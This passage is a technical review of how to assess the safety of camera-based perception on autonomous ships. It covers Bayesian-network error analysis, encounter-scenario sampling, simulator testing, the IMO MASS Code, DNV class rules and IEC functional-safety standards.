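Closed-loop simulation needs many runs to answer each question. In a 2026 conference abstract, Kupjetz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer LBF, proposes a quicker calculation. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain quantities and has a table for each one, giving its probabilities based on the values of the quantities it depends on.

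The network begins with conditions such as visibility, sea state and sensor impairments, which affect how often the detector makes each kind of error. The error rates come from the detector's confusion matrix, a table that counts how often objects of each true class receive each label. The errors lead to hazardous situations, which Kupjetz sorts into the four severity categories of MIL-STD-882E, an American military safety standard, from I (catastrophic) to IV (negligible).

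An invented example shows how the calculation works. A detector misses 10% of fishing vessels in clear air and 30% in haze, and there is haze 10% of the time. Radar finds 80% of the vessels that the camera misses. A vessel therefore stays undetected in 2% of cases in clear air and 6% in haze, which gives an average of

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 2.4%

If an undetected vessel counts as category I, 2.4% of encounters with fishing vessels are in that category. A fishing vessel labelled as a cargo ship might go into category II, because own ship may then fail to give way under Rule 18.

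An analyst can also use the network to reason backwards from a missed vessel to the likely conditions. Haze accounts for 0.6 of the 2.4 percentage points, so there is a 25% chance that an undetected vessel is in haze. The analyst can then compare possible improvements. Halving the misses in haze lowers the total to 2.1%, while a radar that finds 90% of the missed vessels lowers it to 1.2%, so in this example the money is better spent on the radar. According to Kupjetz, such comparisons are one of the main uses of the network.

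The answer depends heavily on which links the analyst includes in the network. Vessels that the camera misses are often small, and small plastic boats also return weak radar echoes. If radar finds only 40% of the vessels that the camera misses, the undetected share is 7.2%, three times the first estimate. Adding the vessel's size and material to the network would represent this dependence, but the analyst has to think of doing so and measure the rates. A confusion matrix from a classifier that sees only cropped pictures omits missed vessels, so the developer needs a detector's matrix, with an extra entry for objects that received no box.

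Kupjetz applied the method to a vision model trained on a public maritime dataset, leaving systems with several sensors and data from real sea trials to future work. The abstract reports no numerical results. The method rates the severity of each error by its worst credible consequence, given the ship's existing safeguards, so it does not show how often a missed vessel leads to a collision. Simulation like DNV's could supply that probability. The network as described also does not include how long an error lasts, which made a large difference in the example of missed frames.

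### Choosing the encounters

All these estimates also depend on which encounters the developer tests. In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (2025), Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues point out that the number of possible encounters grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe them. Some situations arise within months of operation and others perhaps once in a century. The developer has to test situations rare enough that the remaining risk is acceptable, and nobody has settled how rare that is.

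*Ships traffic encounter scenarios generation using sampling and clustering techniques* (Bolbot, Gkerekos and Theotokatos, 2021) shows one way to choose. The own ship, a 75 m cargo vessel off the Norwegian coast, meets a 6 m sailing boat and a 12 m high-speed craft. Eighteen quantities describe an encounter, including the position, speed and direction of each vessel and the wind, waves and current. Testing just three values of each would take 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, combinations. Bolbot and colleagues instead drew 10,000 combinations by Sobol sampling, which spreads points evenly over the range.

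They kept an encounter only if another vessel was less than one nautical mile away, would reach its closest point within ten minutes and would enter a safety zone around own ship. For each one, they calculated risk measures based on DCPA, TCPA, the room left for manoeuvres and the weather. They then used a clustering program to group encounters with similar measures, and chose the encounter nearest each group's average. The chosen encounters included conflicts with the sailing boat, with the fast craft and with both at once.

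Unlike AIS records, the method covers small craft without transponders and situations that have not happened yet. But it treats every speed and position as equally likely, so the share of tests a ship fails would not equal its failure rate at sea.

The selection was also not meant to test perception. The 18 quantities include no visibility, sun angle or detector error, so two encounters with the same geometry fall into the same group even if glare hides the boat in one of them. The crossing example would also fail the limit of one nautical mile, because the ships start about 1.5 nautical miles apart. Unless testers start the vessels further back along their tracks, they would not notice that a detector finds boats too late at long range.

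Vasanthan and colleagues describe a different approach, in which software scores each simulated encounter and then generates more like those the system handled badly. The same method could also search over error models, for instance to find the shortest detection gap that leads to a close pass. People would still review the results, partly because COLREGs terms such as "ample time" are hard to turn into a score.

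MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reports a commercial test in which the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN) ran the navigation software VOYAGER AI through 55 benchmark scenarios from DNV, including head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more vessels. Further tests covered fishing operations, waters near the shore, and dense traffic based on AIS records.

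The article describes tests of navigation decisions and COLREGs compliance but mentions no camera, detector or sensor error, so it gives no evidence that the 55 scenarios test perception. It also gives no scores, although MARIN produced some. The headline uses the word "validates", but the text says only that the test facility will be able to validate collision avoidance systems once it is mature.

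MARIN could repeat the same scenarios with different error models to test how well a planner tolerates bad perception. Running each of the 55 scenarios 1,000 times with each of five error models would take 275,000 runs. A planner that passes all 55 with perfect tracks might fail many of them when a boat disappears from the tracks for 20 seconds at a time.

### The MASS Code

IMO adopted the MASS Code, an international framework for approving autonomous ships, at its Maritime Safety Committee meeting of 13 to 22 May 2026. The Code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory. In December 2026, the committee will take up a framework for gathering experience, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. The Maritime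 Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) suggests that the rules could become mandatory as early as 2028, but IMO's timetable sets that year for developing the mandatory text.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) sets goals instead of detailed technical limits. An autonomous navigation system should comply with the COLREGs and maintain adequate situational awareness. It should continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation, analyse the situation and predict how it will develop. The section on situational awareness gives no minimum recall, detection range or position accuracy. A developer has to propose evaluation criteria and agree them with the flag state, the country where the ship is registered.

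Several provisions of the Code apply to gradual shift. An autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its operational design domain, which for a camera seems to require some form of monitoring. If a system leaves its domain but the ship can still operate safely, the Code calls this a degraded state. If the ship can no longer stay within its own operating limits, it should enter a fallback state planned in advance. The risk assessment should also cover foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once. Heavy rain that weakens both the camera and the radar would be an example.

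Software should be tested throughout its life, and major modifications, including some software updates, can lead to an additional survey. Salt on a lens or a new mix of traffic doesn't count as a modification, so the annual survey might be the first official chance to detect its effect. Ships should store operating data for at least 30 days. That is long enough to investigate an accident but not to show a change over a season, so an owner who wants to measure drift should keep the data longer.

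The Code recommends model tests or simulation before full-scale trials, but IMO states that simulation should not replace full-scale testing. This is sensible for perception, because a trial at sea can reveal errors that nobody included in the error model. The simulation can then repeat those errors in encounters too dangerous to stage.

### Class rules and functional safety

The classification society DNV introduced the AROS class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships, which took effect on 1 January 2025. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* gives their aim as safety at least equal to that of conventional ships. According to DNV's *AROS Class Notations*, they cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions and distinguish four modes, from remote control to full autonomy.

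Vasanthan and colleagues find the same principle of equivalent safety in guidelines from DNV, the Korean Register and Bureau Veritas. For perception, this would mean that the cameras, radar and software together must be at least as good as a human look-out. The principle does not include a measure of how good a human look-out is, and Vasanthan and colleagues note that human performance is hard to measure. A fair comparison would put people and the detector in the same encounters, including some in haze and at dusk, and record the range at which each first reported the other vessel.

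Engineers in other industries often start from a required failure rate. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, they assign each safety function a safety integrity level according to the risk. Higher levels require more evidence from the developer. The MASS Code lists the standard among its references for risk assessment. But IEC 61508 was written mainly for systems whose behaviour engineers can specify in full, and nobody can write down every image in which a detector should report a boat.

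Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, propose combining it with IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems. The Royal Institution of Naval Architects published their paper, which applies the combination to a hypothetical ship that avoids collisions using cameras and a neural network. The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

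- Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class 1.
- Class 2 needs additional methods, such as backup systems and limits on where the ship operates.
- For Class 3, no known methods reduce the risk enough.

Barker and colleagues put their example in Class 2 because the network does not keep learning during use and radar provides a second source of information. The second reason does not apply to the small plastic boat that radar cannot detect.

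They then work through one property, how well the developer has specified what the network must learn. The developer should define the object classes, weather, regions and backgrounds in the training data, write labelling guidelines and have independent people check a sample of the labels. These steps could prevent some of the problems described earlier, such as datasets with almost no small boats. Barker and colleagues present them as quantitative measures, but the example sets no numerical target for any of them and no safety integrity level for the ship.

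A target for dangerous failures would be demanding, because even the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours for a function in continuous use. Showing this through operation alone would take about 300,000 hours without such a failure, or 34 years on one ship.

Barker and colleagues recommend starting with people in control and extending the ship's autonomy as evidence accumulates. A fleet of 100 ships could collect 300,000 hours in 125 days. But the log won't include a boat that every sensor missed, so while people are in control, the crew would have to record the vessels they see and compare them with the system's tracks.
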